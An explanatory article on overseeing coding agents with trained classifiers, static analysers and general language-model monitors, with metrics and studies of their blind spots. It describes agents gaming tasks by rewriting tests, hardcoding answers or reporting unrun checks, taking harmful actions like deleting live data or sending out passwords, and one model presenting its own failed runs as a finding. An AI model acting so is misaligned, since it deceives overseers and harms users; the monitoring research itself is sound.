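# Small specialised monitors, formal tools or general language models: how to oversee an AI that is strongest at code

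## What has to be checked when a model is strongest at code?

A coding agent is a language model that changes software on its own. A developer makes a request in plain words, and the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and tests, and returns a result. Someone then has to decide whether the result is acceptable and whether the agent did anything it should not have done along the way. An agent can write code faster than people can read it, so a monitor does part of this checking. A monitor is any system that checks another model's outputs, actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. It may be a small classifier trained for one task, a tool that analyses programs or proves things about them, or a general-purpose language model instructed to judge the agent's work.

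Choosing between small specialised monitors, formal tools and general language models is harder when the agent is better at programming than anything available to check it. How much harder depends on what being good at code implies about a model's other abilities, and on what the monitor has to detect.

### Capability is more than one number

Ranking models on a single scale is convenient and works for many purposes. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks with graded answers (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds a similar scale and finds that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well. The paper also cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two numbers explained most of the variation.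 One was roughly general capability. The other distinguished models that were strong at coding but poor at vision and maths, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

General ability therefore matters most, and a leaning towards code starts to matter when two models are close overall. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by the standard the group expects of its employees. None of the six met it, including the two that top the index. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported on an earlier round in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In that round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the items on the grading lists, even though the index, as Bogaart and colleagues report, implies a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two. Tasks from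 one research group are a narrow sample.

Splitting the index by subject shows how the two models differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, with a record 170 in maths, but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found something similar for the successors on a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% against 16.4% for Fable 5.2, and they nonetheless call it bad at software engineering. (Safety filters pull down both models' totals in three of the fields, so the overall ranking is rough.)

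A model's skill is also uneven within programming. On a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra beats OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol by seven points, largely because it scores 56% against 37% on one component test. On another component, it scores lower than Sol, 68% against 72%. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) provides the most extreme case. Six agents with similar scores on three mainstream coding benchmarks had to work in four deliberately odd languages. In one of these, Shakespeare, whose programs look like scripts for a play, their scores ranged from 2.5 to 100. The test measures the ability to write code and does not directly measure the ability to check it, but the result is a reason for caution about choosing a monitor for its score on popular languages and then using it to read a company's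 in-house language.

### Code specialists and those who check them

Here, a code specialist is a model that programs much better than it does other tasks, and better than the models available to check it. Developers have a strong commercial incentive to build such models. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that the United States has around 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with some 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Writing is also hard to improve by training because its quality is hard to measure, whereas a program can at least pass or fail its tests.

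Two technical reports show how companies train models to be strong at code. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team started from an existing large model, Kimi K2.5, and continued its training on data that was mostly code. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on software tasks that imitate real sessions in the company's editor. In the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese company Kuaishou trained separate expert models for five areas, including software engineering and terminal work, and merged them into one model.

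Neither model was clearly better at code than the best general models. Composer 2 scored about the same as them and cost less to run, and KAT-Coder-V2 reached 79.6% on a well-known bug-fixing benchmark where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. So the training recipe accounts for only the first half of the definition. Models will more often meet the second half, being ahead of their checkers, because the checkers are weak. A monitor that has to read everything an agent does must be cheap to run, and cheap models tend to be weaker. A model can also be ahead of a checker that is about as strong overall. If GPT-6 Astra checked Fable 5.1, the checker would be slightly stronger overall but slightly weaker at software engineering, on Lee's figures.

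There is a decent argument that such a checker would be useful, because many failures are mismatches between the request and the result, and the request is in ordinary language. Cursor built an internal test set from its own engineers' sessions. The median request in it is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that the *Composer 2 Technical Report* uses for comparison, and several designs may satisfy it. An agent has to work out what the person wanted, and years of extra training on code give it no obvious advantage at that.

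Epoch AI's testers describe mistakes that fit this pattern. In one trial, Epoch AI asked the coding tool Claude Code to copy an interactive web page for an economic model. The copy ran, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's, and it lacked a feature for comparing settings. Anyone who opened the two pages side by side could have noticed these problems. In another trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models, Hong and colleagues recount. Spotting that mistake requires some understanding of the experiment's purpose more than programming skill.

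However, a checker well behind in general ability will probably also be behind in judging intentions, since general ability accounts for so much of the difference between models. Even a checker that matches the specialist at this may judge poorly, because Hong and colleagues found that models did worse at open-ended tasks involving judgement than at clearly defined ones such as coding. The checker also has to follow the code well enough to know what it does, or it cannot tell whether the user got what they asked for. That can mean following a long change, since the median task in Cursor's test set changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public benchmarks.

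### Four things to look for

"Checking the agent's work" covers several jobs that call for different evidence.

Flaws in the code are the most familiar thing to check for. A flaw, whether accidental or deliberate, makes a program do the wrong thing or leaves it open to attack, as when a website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The evidence is in the program, although it may be spread over several files. Programming skill matters more for this check than for any other.

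Harmful actions are things the agent does with its tools while it works, such as deleting a live database, sending passwords to an outside server or turning off a backup. A correctly written command can still be harmful. Deleting a table is routine if the table is a scratch copy but disastrous if it holds customers' orders, so a monitor needs to know what the user allowed and what the agent had already learnt about the system. That information is in the trajectory, the full record of the messages, tool calls and results in the agent's session.

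An agent can also cheat on the task, for example by rewriting a failing test so that it passes, building the expected answers into the program, or reporting checks that it never ran. The monitor has to compare what the agent did with what the task was meant to achieve, and the finished code may show little sign of cheating. Memorised solutions are similarly hard to detect. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, OpenAI stopped reporting results on one popular coding benchmark after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Because those solutions were correct, reading them line by line would have revealed nothing wrong.

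A coding agent can also produce harmful text, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon, in a chat message, a comment or a document. Online platforms have moderated such text for years, and a monitor needs little programming skill to recognise it. Malicious software falls between harmful text and faulty code, because it works as intended but has a harmful purpose.

A change to a project can pass some of these checks and fail others, so a monitor's good record at finding security flaws is weak evidence that it would notice a rewritten test.

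### The three families of monitor

A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learnt from labelled examples to make one narrow judgement. It reads one kind of text, such as a function, a command or a chat message, and returns a label or a score for how likely the text is to be bad. It runs quickly and needs no instructions. Because it learns what counts as bad from its examples, detecting a new kind of offence generally requires collecting new ones. The smallest kind of classifier is the probe, which reads the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Using a probe therefore requires access to the model's internals.

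Formal tools work on the program itself. A static analyser searches code for flaws by fixed rules, without running it, and lists its findings, typically with the line and the rule concerned. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A user's casual request is not precise enough to serve as a specification, and neither tool will detect from the program alone that the agent deleted something it should have kept.

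The last family is general monitors, which are general-purpose language models instructed to judge another model's work. They can process almost anything that fits into their input, including the user's request, the code, the trajectory and a written policy. They return a verdict or a score, often with reasons. Rewriting the instructions can be enough to change what they look for. But they cost more per case than a small classifier, and their verdicts depend on how well they interpret their input.

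### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of bad cases that a monitor catches. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad.

People easily confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of the alarms are false; it means that 5% of the harmless cases set one off, and when nearly all cases are harmless, that can swamp everything else. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Monitor A has the better recall, monitor B the lower false-positive rate:

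| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Dangerous actions caught | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 500 | about 50 |
| Precision | under 2% | about 14% |

Monitor A catches one more dangerous action than Monitor B but raises about 450 more false alarms. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing A's alarms takes about 42 hours and reviewing B's takes just under five. A might still be the right choice where a single miss would be disastrous, provided the reviewers are still paying attention after 400 false alarms. Another option is a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes only the suspicious cases to one that needs more.

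The general rule, with the base rate standing for the share of cases that are bad, is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If one action in a thousand is dangerous and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous ones, half of its alarms will be real only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.09% of harmless actions, or one in 1,100. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would barely increase the share of alarms that are real.

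If the monitor blocks actions instead of reporting them, false alarms add up over a session. If errors were independent, which real ones seldom are, the probability of at least one interruption over 100 harmless actions would be above 99% for monitor A and about 39% for monitor B. False-alarm rates per action and per trajectory are therefore different quantities, and a comparison between two monitors has to use the same one for both.

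Many monitors return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

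A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. A monitor that scores 80% of bad cases above every harmless case, and scatters the other 20% at random among the harmless ones, has an AUROC of 0.9 and can catch 80% of the bad cases without a false alarm. One that scores every bad case above 90% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 10% also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches nothing until it has flagged a tenth of all harmless work. For rare dangers, recall at a very low false-positive rate is therefore more informative than AUROC.

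Precision has the opposite weakness, because it changes with the share of cases that are bad. Monitor A's precision would be about 95% on a test set in which half the examples are bad, but it is below 2% in the example above, with the same recall and false-positive rate.

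## Can a small trained classifier find security flaws in code?

Researchers have been training classifiers to find security flaws in code since around 2007 (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2025, *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection*). The results are mixed and depend a lot on which harmless code the classifier has to tell apart from the flawed code.

### From old fixes to a verdict

The training data comes from security flaws that developers have already fixed. An open-source project's history keeps the code from before and after each change, and public catalogues record which changes were security fixes. Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, started from 30,987 such fixes in seven programming languages. They rebuilt both versions of each file, removed the comments, which might mention the flaw,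 and split the files into functions. They labelled each function from before the fix "vulnerable" and its counterpart from after the fix "safe".

The team labelled a line as vulnerable if the fix deleted or replaced it. This fails when a fix only adds code, such as a missing check, because there is no old line to label. About a fifth of the vulnerable functions ended up without line labels.

Building the classifier also requires a model that has already learnt a lot about code. This can be a small code model such as CodeBERT or UniXcoder, with about 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of these small models can read at most 512 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. It can also be a large language model (LLM) with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which can read far more text at once.

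Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the labelled functions. With a small model, developers can adjust every parameter. With a larger one this takes a lot of memory, so they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's big tables of numbers, W, as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so training sets only about 65,500 numbers.

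The ratio of safe to vulnerable examples in the training data also matters. In PrimeVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions, safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 33 to 1. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, trained five small models on a set with the same imbalance. The models labelled almost everything safe, and their average recall was below 10%. When the team discarded most of the safe examples to balance the set, average recall rose to 75%, but the false-positive rate rose from under 1% to about 26%.

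Finally, developers can have the LLM write "vulnerable" or "safe" as text, or they can attach a classification head, a small extra network that turns the model's internal representation of the function into a probability that it is vulnerable. Ouchebara and Dupont tried both with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On PrimeVul, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.57 with text and 0.74 with a classification head. The two runs also started from different versions of Llama, so the head may not explain the whole difference.

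Developers who lack good training examples can get them from a larger model, a technique called distillation. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short pieces of flawed code, each with a label and an explanation, and trained smaller models on them. An automatic check keeps examples that compile and are short, but it doesn't test whether the labels are right. GPT-4o's mistakes can therefore reach the smaller models, although human experts revise the examples when a model learns poorly from them.

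### Evidence that training helps

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of fine-tuned models with prompted ones, which get instructions but no extra training. Their test set contained 25,536 C and C++ functions from 99 projects, 646 of them vulnerable, all from changes made between October 2023 and October 2024. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of harmless functions it correctly passes, so guessing scores 50%. The fine-tuned models averaged about 68% and the prompted ones about 54%. The often-quoted 14% advantage is this difference in percentage points.

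The average somewhat overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because several of the prompted models flagged practically every function. CodeLlama 13B had a recall and a false-positive rate of 100%. The gap is smaller between the best fine-tuned model, at 71.3%, and the best prompted model, at 62.7%. The prompted models were also weak by present standards. The newest, GPT-5 Mini, did better than its predecessor GPT-4o Mini on a subset of the test, but worse than most of the fine-tuned models.

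PDBERT, a model with 125 million parameters, performed best overall, narrowly ahead of a fine-tuned model with 33 billion. Before any fine-tuning, PDBERT's developers had trained it to predict which statements in a program control which others and where each piece of data comes from. Li and colleagues credit this training for its lead.

PDBERT's precision, however, was only 8%. It caught about 390 of the 646 vulnerable functions but also flagged about 4,480 harmless ones, more than eleven false alarms for every real flaw it caught. That would be too many for a monitor that blocks code. It might still help reviewers decide what to look at first, since the flagged functions made up 19% of the total and contained 60% of the flaws.

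Ouchebara and Dupont got much higher scores with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on the whole training set and then, for each function under test, tuned it again on the six most similar training examples. On BigVul, an older collection, it reached an F1 of 0.97, against 0.94 for UniXcoder, a model one sixty-fourth the size. On PrimeVul, which has cleaner labels and fewer duplicates, the two models tied at 0.77, but Llama scored only 0.74 without the second round of tuning. The same Llama scored 0.41 when prompted without examples. Half of the functions in these tests were vulnerable, so precision would be far lower in ordinary code.

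Small models can also help explain another tool's findings. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to write short security reports on a company's own hardware, so that the company doesn't have to send its code elsewhere. The prompt already contains the correct verdict and the evidence for it, so the results don't measure detection. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one model's verdicts from 4.8% to 96.6%, but another model, StarCoder2-7B, stated the right verdict only 43.7% of the time.

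### Does the classifier recognise the flaw or its surroundings?

Suppose a function copies data from the network into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the data's length. Adding one line that checks the length removes the flaw but leaves the function's name, variables and purpose unchanged.

A classifier could learn to recognise a missing check, or it could learn that C functions handling network data are often flawed, which is true and much easier to learn. This easier rule works well if the safe examples in a test are unrelated functions, such as one that formats dates. A test is harder if it pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, because the two differ only in the flaw. The easier rule gives both versions the same verdict, so it is right about exactly one of them. Recall then equals the false-positive rate, and balanced accuracy is 50% however often the classifier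 flags code.

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call the semantic trap, in which a model learns the context in which flaws appear instead of the flaws themselves. They built two datasets from the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions, adding the repaired versions to one and unrelated safe functions to the other. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset. Some runs trained the model to give only a verdict, and others trained it to write out its reasoning first, imitating explanations by a stronger LLM that had seen the right answer.

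The results for Llama 3.1 8B are typical. The last column is recall minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for a model that cannot tell the two classes apart:

| Training | Test | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated safe code, verdict only | Unrelated safe code | 85% | 24% | 61 points |
| Unrelated safe code, verdict only | Repaired versions | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
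| Repaired versions, verdict only | Repaired versions | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| Unrelated safe code, with reasoning | Repaired versions | 69% | 65% | 5 points |
| Repaired versions, with reasoning | Repaired versions | 60% | 54% | 6 points |

A model that did well on the usual kind of test still flagged 94% of the functions that developers had already repaired. Its accuracy on the paired test was 58%, while always answering "vulnerable" would have scored about 57%.

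The same model's recall rose from 85% to 97% between the two tests, although both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. The two test portions must therefore differ, and some functions in the paired test may have been in the model's unpaired training data. If so, the model may have flagged some repaired functions because it had memorised the vulnerable versions, and the 94% figure would overstate the problem. This would not explain why the models trained on pairs did only slightly better than guessing.

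Huang and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning reduces the trap but lowers recall. By the table's figures, it reduces the trap very little. The false-positive rate on repaired code fell by 30 points, but recall fell by 28, so the model mostly flagged less code, whether flawed or repaired. Reasoning did make the models more consistent when the team rewrote the test functions without changing what they do. F1 fell by 4 to 7 points for the verdict-only models and by about 1 point at most for those trained with reasoning.

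The written reasoning also gives some idea of why the models make errors. Another LLM sorted the errors into categories, so the proportions are approximate. Models often raised false alarms because they misread the order in which code runs or were wrong about what a library function does. In one setting, these two mistakes accounted for about half of a model's false alarms but only 11% of its misses.

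These findings are compatible with the 68% that fine-tuned models averaged in Li and colleagues' test. Only a few per cent of the safe functions in that test can have been repaired versions, and the security fixes had left nearly all the others unchanged. The models could tell risky-looking functions from ordinary ones to a useful degree, but a monitor with only this skill would judge repairs poorly. If it flagged a function and the coding agent fixed it correctly, the monitor would probably flag it again.

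Shu and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others. Their safe functions were also repaired versions of vulnerable ones, yet a fine-tuned GPT-4o with a few worked examples in its prompt reached 72% accuracy, compared with 60% for the best small model. GPT-4o is not a small model, and its original training data may have included some of this code, since the fixes date from 2016 to 2023. The team also split the functions at random, so similar edits from a single fix could be in both the training and the test data. Still, this is the best evidence here that a trained model can learn something about the flaws themselves. The team's line-level F1 of 0.66 comes from an easier task, finding the flawed lines in functions already known to be vulnerable.

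### More alarms or fewer, but no better aim

Training changes a model's verdicts even if it does not teach the model to recognise flaws. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) argue in *Calibration Without Comprehension* that it mainly changes how readily the model answers "vulnerable".

Zibaeirad and Vieira's benchmark, CWE-Trace, contains 417 flaws from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, each with the code before and after the fix. Two reviewers checked the samples by hand, removed edits unrelated to security and kept the related functions and definitions a reader would need. About a quarter of the samples date from 2025, later than the training data of most of the models tested. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models without fine-tuning and 15 made by fine-tuning three base models on each of five public datasets.

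No model scored much above the 50% that guessing would give. CodeLlama without fine-tuning did best, at 52.1%, and the best fine-tuned model got 50.4%. The static analyser Semgrep caught 0.3% of the older flaws and none of those from 2025.

Some models with similar accuracy made opposite errors. Zibaeirad and Vieira measure this by subtracting the percentage of repaired samples a model gets right from the percentage of vulnerable samples it gets right. A model that always answers "vulnerable" scores +100, and one that always answers "safe" scores −100. On the older flaws, DeepSeek-R1 scored +95 and GPT-4.1-mini scored −86, though both were right about half the time.

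Fine-tuning moved models along this scale without making them more accurate. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B on the older flaws, when the prompt gave no hint about what to look for:

| Training data | Vulnerable samples flagged | Repaired samples passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% |
| MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% | 49.9% |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 49.4% |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 48.9% |

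(Of the two remaining datasets, one produced a model that passed nearly everything, and the other a model that rarely gave a usable answer at all.)

Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute the bias mostly to the base model and describe it as stable and hard to correct. But their figures suggest that the training data matters at least as much, because the same Llama model passed almost everything or flagged almost everything depending on the dataset used to train it. Their before-and-after comparison for DeepSeek-R1 does little to settle this, since they list a 7-billion-parameter version without fine-tuning and a 32-billion-parameter version with it. The central claim holds whichever explanation is right, because accuracy stayed near 50% regardless of the direction of the bias.

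The one large improvement was of the same sort. Fine-tuning taught Qwen3-4B to answer, and its score rose from 11.9% to as much as 50.4%. The original model had declined to answer in most cases, and the benchmark counts a refusal as an error.

Qwen3-4B gained about as much on 2025 flaws of types outside its training labels as on types the labels covered. A model that had learnt particular flaws should also have done best on the covered types. Training did help models name some types of flaw. Models trained on a dataset that labels only five types named those five correctly 27 to 33 points more often, but did not improve on any other type. Only 15 of the older samples are of those five types, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

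Kernel code is among the hardest kinds of code. The fine-tuned models had also trained mostly on isolated functions, while the test gave them longer passages with context, so they may have failed partly because the format changed. The models were also fairly small or old, so the results are little guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with the same training.

### Size, labels and context

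There is only weak evidence that a bigger model helps. In Li and colleagues' tests, going from 6.7 to 33 billion parameters raised a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder's score from 69.0% to 70.5%, while CodeLlama's fell from 69.5% at 7 billion to 65.7% at 34 billion. Shu and colleagues also concluded that size was not decisive. A company that wants to run a detector on every change therefore gives up little accuracy by choosing a smaller model, which is cheaper to run.

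Bad labels are a more likely cause. Developers often tidy up other code in the same change as a security fix, and simple labelling methods then mark every changed function as vulnerable. Standards for label accuracy in this field are low. Huang and colleagues defend their three source datasets partly on the ground that more than half of the labels in each are accurate. Zibaeirad and Vieira compared 281 training samples with their own hand-checked labels for the same flaws and found that about 31% had the wrong flaw type. Errors in test labels would also lower the score of even a perfect detector, but scores were no better on CWE-Trace, whose labels are hand-checked. Errors in the training labels therefore remain a possible cause, and Zibaeirad and Vieira favour better training pairs as the remedy.

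Most small models cut off any code after the first 512 tokens. Li and colleagues examined 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. They found that in 27% of the pairs the two versions were identical up to the cut, so a model in training would receive the same text twice with opposite labels. Selecting the lines most likely to matter before cutting improved performance by 4% on average.

Some flaws can't be seen by reading a single function, however long it is. In one kernel flaw from 2024, a definition in another file stored a yes-or-no value where the code needed a count of users. The function that set the value looked fine by itself, but the kernel could release memory that was still in use. Li and colleagues likewise found most models weak on permission flaws, which can't be spotted without knowing who should be allowed to do what.

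Supplying the missing context made little difference to accuracy in CWE-Trace. Average accuracy on samples that spanned several functions or files was within 2.3 points of accuracy on single functions, with or without fine-tuning. Even so, a detector limited to one function at a time is poorly suited to checking a coding agent, whose changes can run to hundreds of lines.

### When the mistakes are unfamiliar

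All of these detectors learnt mainly from mistakes that people made, or from a larger model's textbook examples of the same mistakes. None of these studies measures how well a detector finds the flaws that coding agents introduce in their own work. The question is becoming pressing. Akhond and colleagues cite a study of 128,018 GitHub projects which estimates that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents and reports more vulnerabilities in projects that used them. (The agents need not be the cause, since projects that adopt them may differ in other ways.)

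The closest evidence on how small classifiers would handle AI-written code comes from testing them on code from a new source. Li and colleagues' five small models lost 5.9 points of balanced accuracy on the newer collection compared with a test set resembling their training data. Average recall dropped from 75% to 58%, so the models missed many more flaws. Performance might drop less on AI-written code, because language models learn to program from human code and may well repeat human mistakes. It might also drop much more if the AI writing the code is a specialist that has stopped making common mistakes.

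When code contains fewer flaws, a larger share of a detector's warnings tend to be false. PDBERT's precision was 8% when 2.5% of functions were vulnerable. If a specialist model wrote code in which only 0.5% were vulnerable, and PDBERT's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall below 2%. Recall would probably fall too, because a model that never forgets a length check can still misunderstand who may read a file, and its remaining flaws would be the kind these detectors find hardest to detect.

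Developers could retrain the detector on the specialist's own mistakes, but there may not be enough of them. Li and colleagues found 646 vulnerable functions in a year of public C and C++ fixes, compared with 5,431 in their training set. One model's mistakes would accumulate more slowly, people would have to find each flaw before labelling it, and the developer might replace the model in the meantime. A few hundred pairs of flawed and repaired code from the agent would still be enough to test the detector. If it classifies both versions the same way in most pairs, its alarms carry little information about that agent's mistakes.

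## What can static analysis and formal proof guarantee?

Static analysers and proof checkers examine a program's logic and don't need to be trained on past mistakes. This is useful when the programmer is an AI specialised in code, whose errors may not resemble any in a training set. An analyser, however, lists only the places where code matches one of its rules, so an empty list means only that no rule matched. A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, but only for the properties that someone wrote into the specification.

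### Following data from source to sink

Many security flaws occur when a program uses data from an outsider in a risky operation without first making it safe. An analyser's rule for such a flaw specifies three kinds of function. Sources bring outside data into the program, for example by reading a web request. Sinks perform the risky operation, such as running a database command. Sanitisers make data safe, for instance by removing characters with a special meaning in a command.

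The analyser marks data from a source as tainted, follows it through assignments and function calls, and marks whatever it flows into. If a tainted value reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser, the analyser raises an alert and lists the steps from source to sink. In one trace from *ZeroFalse* by Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), the program reads a field from a web request, decodes it, and sends the database a command containing the result.

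CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, converts a project into a database that describes the code's structure and how data moves through it, then runs its rules as queries on that database. Semgrep searches the code for patterns and tracks data less precisely.

CodeQL and Semgrep both raise false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a Java test program that stores a visitor's text in a table under one label and a fixed, harmless text under another. The program then fetches the harmless text and uses it in a system command. The visitor's text never reaches the command, but both tools raise an alert because they detect that it went into the table and that something came out, without tracking the labels. Following data exactly takes a lot of computation, so analysers that must handle millions of lines of code often give up this kind of precision for speed.

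More computing power would help, but only up to a point, because Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any tool that always gives an answer about what a program does and is always right. A tool that never misses a certain kind of flaw must therefore raise false alarms on some programs.

Popular analysers both raise false alarms and miss flaws. If a project reads input through its own function and no rule lists that function as a source, the analyser doesn't track that input. Some flaws involve no tainted data, such as a function that fails to check a user's permissions.

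Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, measured both problems on real projects. They ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects, each with a known serious flaw, and looked at the ten rules that raised the most false alarms. Those rules applied to 81 of the known flaws and found 7 of them. They also raised 19,456 false alerts, or about 116 per project version. (The selection makes CodeQL look noisier than it would with all its rules, and an automatic procedure counted an alert as false if it didn't lead to the known flaw.)

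The team then checked 500 of the false reports by hand. In 37% of them, CodeQL had missed a check or a property of the program that made the data safe. Another 29% concerned code that no attacker could reach, such as tests and offline tools. In 28%, CodeQL was wrong about who controlled the data or who could see the output, for example by classing an administrator as an untrusted user. Most of these alerts described the flow of data correctly but were wrong about whether it was a security problem. That often depends on facts the rule doesn't cover.

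### Accuracy on code that AI wrote

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation and Vulnerability Detection* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between static analysers and human reviewers. GPT-4o criticised and revised its own drafts to produce 1,080 Python samples, for tasks that each invite a particular type of flaw. Reviewers found that type of flaw in 39% of the samples. CodeQL caught about a third of the flawed samples, and Semgrep a little over half.

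Semgrep often flagged the wrong samples, even though the share it rated secure (60%) was close to the reviewers' figure (61%). Only 52% of its alarms were right, compared with the 39% expected from flagging samples at random. Alarms on samples that both tools flagged were right 76% of the time, but caught only 30% of the flaws.

The table shows these results alongside two tests on other code. Xiong and Zhang ran the analysers on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted flaw. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) compares C and C++ code from before and after security fixes over a decade. The false-positive rates for GPT-4o's code were calculated from the published precision and recall.

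| Code tested | Analyser | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Java test programs | CodeQL | 97% | 68% | 60% |
| Small Java test programs | Semgrep | 90% | 75% | 56% |
| Python written by GPT-4o | CodeQL | 34% | about 11% | 67% |
| Python written by GPT-4o | Semgrep | 54% | about 32% | 52% |
| C and C++ before and after fixes | Semgrep | 47% | 48% | about 49% |

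CodeQL had 97% recall on the Java test programs but found only 7 of 81 flaws in real Java projects, so the test result is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. The test programs are short and use standard functions, which probably makes the path from source to sink unusually easy to follow.

In the C and C++ test, Semgrep flagged repaired code slightly more often than flawed code. Nearly two thirds of its findings came from one generic rule that matched both versions equally often. On the Linux kernel flaws in CWE-Trace, Semgrep caught almost nothing. Its alarms did not help to tell a flaw from its repair in either case, and many trained classifiers had the same weakness.

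A static analyser can have high precision and still be poor at detecting insecure code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that 80% to 83% of the alarms on code by two Qwen models were right in one benchmark. But 81% to 87% of that code was insecure, so a tool that flagged programs at random would have been right at least as often. In another benchmark, Semgrep flagged 32% of the exploitable applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had written, so even a developer who read its output carefully would have had no warning from it about the rest.

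Rules made for the task can do much better. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, including 12 written for the specific scenarios in its tests. CodeQL's results matched a manual check on 37 of 40 outputs, with 95% precision and 90% recall. But the sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, which overstates recall if most outputs are unflagged. If CodeQL flagged one output in five and its error rates for flagged and unflagged outputs stayed the same, recall would be about 70%. That is still twice the general rules' recall on GPT-4o's code, but writing such rules requires knowing in advance which flaws to look for.

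### Language models as filters

A language model can consider much of the context that a rule leaves out, such as that a file is only a test, that a function is for administrators, or that the program fetched the harmless entry from the table. Several teams have therefore had a model read each alert and decide whether it is real.

The largest reductions in false positives come with more missed flaws. On the OWASP Benchmark, four analysers together flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. Xiong and Zhang gave these alerts to Claude Sonnet 4 running in SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model open files and run commands, and the false-positive rate fell to 6.3%. But the model also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%.

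The losses varied widely by type of flaw. The model wrongly dismissed about 1% of the flaws that let outsiders tamper with database commands and 2% of those involving system commands, but 77% of those involving weak encryption and 85% of those involving weak hashing (a related method of protecting data). The model is good at checking whether untrusted data reaches a command, but it tends to treat outdated encryption as a lapse in good practice rather than a security flaw. An operator could let the model close alerts of the types it judges well and send the rest to a person.

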